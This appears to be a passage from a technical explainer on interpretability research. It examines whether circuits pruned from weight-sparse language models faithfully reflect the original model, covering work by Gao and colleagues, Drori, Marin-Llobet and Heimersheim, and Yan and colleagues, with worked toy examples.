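The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it relies on an attention head. An attention head gives each position in the text a key and a value, and gives the current position a query. It multiplies the query by every key, turns the products into shares that add up to one, and uses these shares to average the values. In this circuit, the key is the signal that detects an opening mark, and the value is the signal for the mark's kind, which is positive for double and negative for single. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends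 mostly to the opening mark and copies its value to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the model's error by 0.000026 nats per token, less than a fifth of the increase from removing the signal, so the simplification is good but not exact.

The original model evidently needs the circuit's nodes, since it did the task badly without them. But this doesn't establish that the nodes do the same thing in the whole model as in the circuit.

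To tell whether a pruned network shows what the original was computing, we have to look at how its nodes behave in the whole model. One channel in the quotation-mark circuit was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, including on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it was clean, and found that other nodes had less consistent meanings.

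### A prediction that held in the unpruned model

The strongest evidence of faithfulness comes from the task of closing a list with one bracket or two. According to the circuit, the model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. With invented figures and a threshold of 0.15, the problem looks like this:

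| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one closing bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of trick on the unpruned model. It failed on long nested lists, and its failures tracked the activity of the channel that stores the nesting depth. A code comment containing unmatched brackets also made it close a flat list twice. Knowing only which nodes matter would not have been enough to predict these errors.

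Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. This is only weak evidence that they count the same way, since many mechanisms could get worse as the text gets longer.

The description also leaves out eleven channels from an attention layer and 48 units from a later layer. Together these have 1,217 connections, compared with 283 for the six channels it covers. The researchers removed the attention layer, which seemed only to amplify the depth signal, and strengthened the remaining signal to compensate.

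Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard. Under this standard, if two values of a node supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them should make no difference. Nor should replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's activity with its activity on some other text. Mean ablation is an easier test because it tries only one replacement. In early experiments, they found the condition on irrelevant nodes much harder to meet.

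### Readable circuits that the original doesn't use

Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with transformers trained on simple stories. There were three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the question task, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori could also read the circuits. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, so Drori used zero ablation for the rest of the project.

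Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a male name had to continue with "is" and one about a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version needed about 10, so the method does distinguish the two, but there is no reason to expect the original model to contain a circuit for the nonsense version.

A search can create a behaviour like this because the choice of nodes itself holds information. In a model with 10,000 nodes, for example, specifying which 30 to keep would take about 290 bits. Drori also cites earlier work in which masks alone made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

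The pruned circuit for choosing "he" or "she" is missing an important step. In the original model, an attention head attends from the end of the sentence to the name. The circuit has no query or key nodes, so its head attends equally to every word. It still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the sentence still indicates the gender. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, even though that is a large part of what the original does.

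Other nodes changed their meaning. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | In the circuit | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| In the first layer | Negative for female names | Positive for male names |
| An attention output | Signals the first name's gender at the end of the sentence | Doesn't depend on the first name there |
| A later output | Negative for questions | Doesn't separate questions from statements |

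The first-layer node is the least worrying, because it is higher for male names than for female ones in both the pruned circuit and the original model. Deletions elsewhere may only have shifted its level. The other two nodes carry information in the circuit that they don't carry in the original, so their labels would be wrong for the original.

### One hundred runs, two different rules

Drori's most direct test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name's gender. In the sentences used for the pruning search, the two names always had opposite genders, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

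The original model got 89% of the opposite-gender sentences right and 81% of the same-gender ones. It can't have been relying mainly on the second rule, which would get nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error of 0.15. Many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences. They used the rule that the original didn't use. Changing only the random start could produce a circuit that behaved in the opposite way on these sentences.

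The masks also vary between runs. For the image classifier from *Sparse but Not Simpler*, two identical runs of a similar search on a graphics processor produced masks that differed on 3% of the nodes (roughly 2,200 of 74,160). Drori's results show that a different mask can change the rule, though it doesn't have to.

### How normalisation makes a weak signal strong

Part of the explanation may be layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a transformer at a steady overall size. In its simplest form, it divides each number in a list by

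√(average of the squared numbers)

Suppose the first of four numbers carries the signal for the right answer, and the original model holds (2, 4, 4, 8). Normalisation divides each number by 5, so the signal becomes 0.4. If pruning removes most of the nodes and leaves (0.2, 0, 0, 0), normalisation divides by 0.1 and the signal becomes 2. The pruned circuit's signal is a tenth of the original model's before normalisation, but five times the original's afterwards.

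Drori found that the numbers entering the final normalisation were smaller in the pruned models. To stop the pruned models from benefiting from this, Drori ran the original model on each batch of text, saved its normalisation divisors and used them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same error.

Freezing the divisors didn't reliably make the circuits faithful. In a model with 3,072 channels, circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences, but in one with 1,024 channels they generalised worse. Drori was surprised by this and warns that it may be partly luck, because all 100 runs for a given model and task shared one group of search settings, which might have suited one model and not the other.

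### Testing a circuit with random deletions

Drori criticizes only the pruning algorithm and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a dead end. Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Drori also thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name.

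In one test, Drori deleted each node from the original model separately and checked whether each circuit contained the 20 most important nodes. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep the model's activity within its usual range. Leaving them out of an explanation might be reasonable.

A commenter on Drori's post argued that the underlying problem is deleting every node outside the circuit. In a large network, a search can almost always find nodes whose removal leaves the desired answer, because it can break up groups of nodes whose effects normally cancel. The commenter proposed deleting only some of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, selected at random or chosen to make the circuit fail, since a faithful circuit should work whichever of them remain.

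An invented example shows how this could catch the wrong pronoun rule. Three nodes add to the score for "her", and a negative total means "him":

- G adds 2 if the first name is female and −2 if it is male.
- H adds 1 if the second name is male and −1 if it is female.
- K always adds the opposite of H.

H and K cancel, so the whole network follows the first name. The table gives the totals when the first name is female and the right answer is "her":

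| Nodes left | Second name male | Second name female |
|---|---|---|
| G, H and K | 2 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 2 |
| G and H | 3 | 1 |
| G and K | 1 | 3 |
| H | 1 | −1 |
| H and K | 0 | 0 |

If the search uses only opposite-gender sentences, it could return H alone as a circuit, since H gives the right answer on all of them. But restoring K reduces the total to zero, so the random test rejects H even without a same-gender sentence. G passes because it gives the right answer whatever else remains.

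The commenter added that an adversary choosing the deletions needs limits, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter suggested making it choose one set of deletions for a whole batch of examples.

### Testing single weights in the whole model

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided misleading masks by deleting one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model intact. They used two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori. A language model wrote a rule for when each weight matters, and the rule had to work on new text.

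To score a rule, they delete the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule says it matters. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restore the weight only where the rule says it doesn't matter, and call the share repaired the inverse. The score is the smaller of

recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose the model's error is 3.00 with the weight and 3.10 without it. If restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the error to 3.01, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 3.08, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always".

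The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the average score over ten more pieces of fresh text had to be reliably high:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh piece of text | Ten fresh pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
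| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The strictest test widened the gap between sparse and dense models, because most of the rules for dense models depended on the particular text in the sample. Using other language models to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the tested models.

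These results support Drori's view that sparse training may be useful even though the pruning search is flawed. Some weights have a role in the whole model that can be recognised without using a mask. For example, one unit that responds to numbers has nine input weights, and different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

One weight from the quotation-mark circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Rules based only on the current token failed to describe when this weight matters, with a best score of −0.98. Rules that also used tokens up to eight positions back scored as high as 0.83. A weight that fails the test may have a clear role that the available rules can't express. But even a perfect rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes or how it works with other weights.

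### Rewriting a dense model in sparse parts

Sparse training produces a new model, but people often want to understand an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between them at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other kind. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore contains a usable signal for the kind of quotation mark, but it may calculate or use that signal differently from the sparse model.

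Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote the dense model's own weights. They approximated a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. The method sets the weights so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on sample text.

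They ranked these units by their estimated effect on a task and tested the highest-ranked ones in two ways. The task score is the model's average preference for right answers over wrong ones:

- sufficiency = score with all other units at their averages ÷ score of the full replacement
- necessity = score of the full replacement − score with the circuit's units at their averages

They began with one matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Sample text of 16,384 tokens was enough to bring the model's error within 0.001 of the original's. On all four tasks, circuits made of the new units needed fewer connections than circuits from two methods that train a replacement. This was also true for one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters.

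These circuits are comparatively small, but their units still have many connections. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, and the main version of the method halves the number of nonzero weights, which works out to an average of 1,536 connections for each of the 768 new units. Nobody could trace that many by hand the way Gao and colleagues traced their nine.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices:

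| Model | Tokens used | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Rewritten GPT-2, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Trained to be sparse | 2.884 billion | 3.45 |

The small errors from each matrix added up, and fine-tuning the nonzero weights repaired much of the damage. The token counts exclude the text originally used to train GPT-2, so they measure how much text it takes to rewrite an existing model, not to create a sparse one from scratch.

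The rewritten model's circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks. On two of them, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit barely reduced the score or even raised it. This is a poor test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because the sparse-trained model was only about 68% sparse, compared with about 99.9% for their sparsest models. Its circuits also couldn't include attention channels, although attention is important for finding earlier words.

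Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a circuit matches the original model, because the tests compare it only with the rewritten one. Two models can have almost the same average error and still disagree on particular inputs. Yan and colleagues also warn that the new units aren't unique. A different sample of text, starting point or level of sparsity can produce different ones.

### What carries over to tiny networks

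Drori's same-gender test applies to any pruned network. If several rules fit the examples, the pruning procedure can keep one that the original network didn't use, as Mozer and Smolensky's did with the toy trains. For an algorithmic task, a researcher can easily generate inputs on which the candidate rules give different outputs. Recording what each surviving unit does before and after pruning would also show whether its meaning changed.

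The random-deletion test becomes exact for a network as small as ARC's, which has 432 weights and 16 units. ARC's description covers five of the units. The other 11 can be on or off in 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, so a researcher could test them all instead of searching for the worst one.

A mask over a few units leaves little room for creating a new behaviour, since choosing five units out of 16 takes only about 12 bits, compared with 290 in the earlier example. Masks over single weights leave much more room. Choosing which 46 of the 432 weights to keep, the number left after ten rounds of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), takes about 207 bits. IMP retrains the surviving weights rather than searching for a mask that does the task. Retraining is an even easier way to introduce a new behaviour, so a pruned network could pass a nonsense task by learning it.

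One check is to apply the final IMP mask to the original network's trained weights, without retraining. If the result still does the task, the original contained a working version of the circuit. If it fails, the circuit may depend on what the network learned during retraining, or it may need only small weight adjustments to compensate for the deletions.

The missing attention pattern is specific to transformers, and ARC's networks have no layer normalisation to amplify a weak signal. But a similar problem can arise in any network whose answer is its largest output. Making all the outputs 1,000 times smaller doesn't change which is largest, so a pruned network can score perfectly with only a small fraction of the original signal. Comparing output sizes as well as answers would reveal this.
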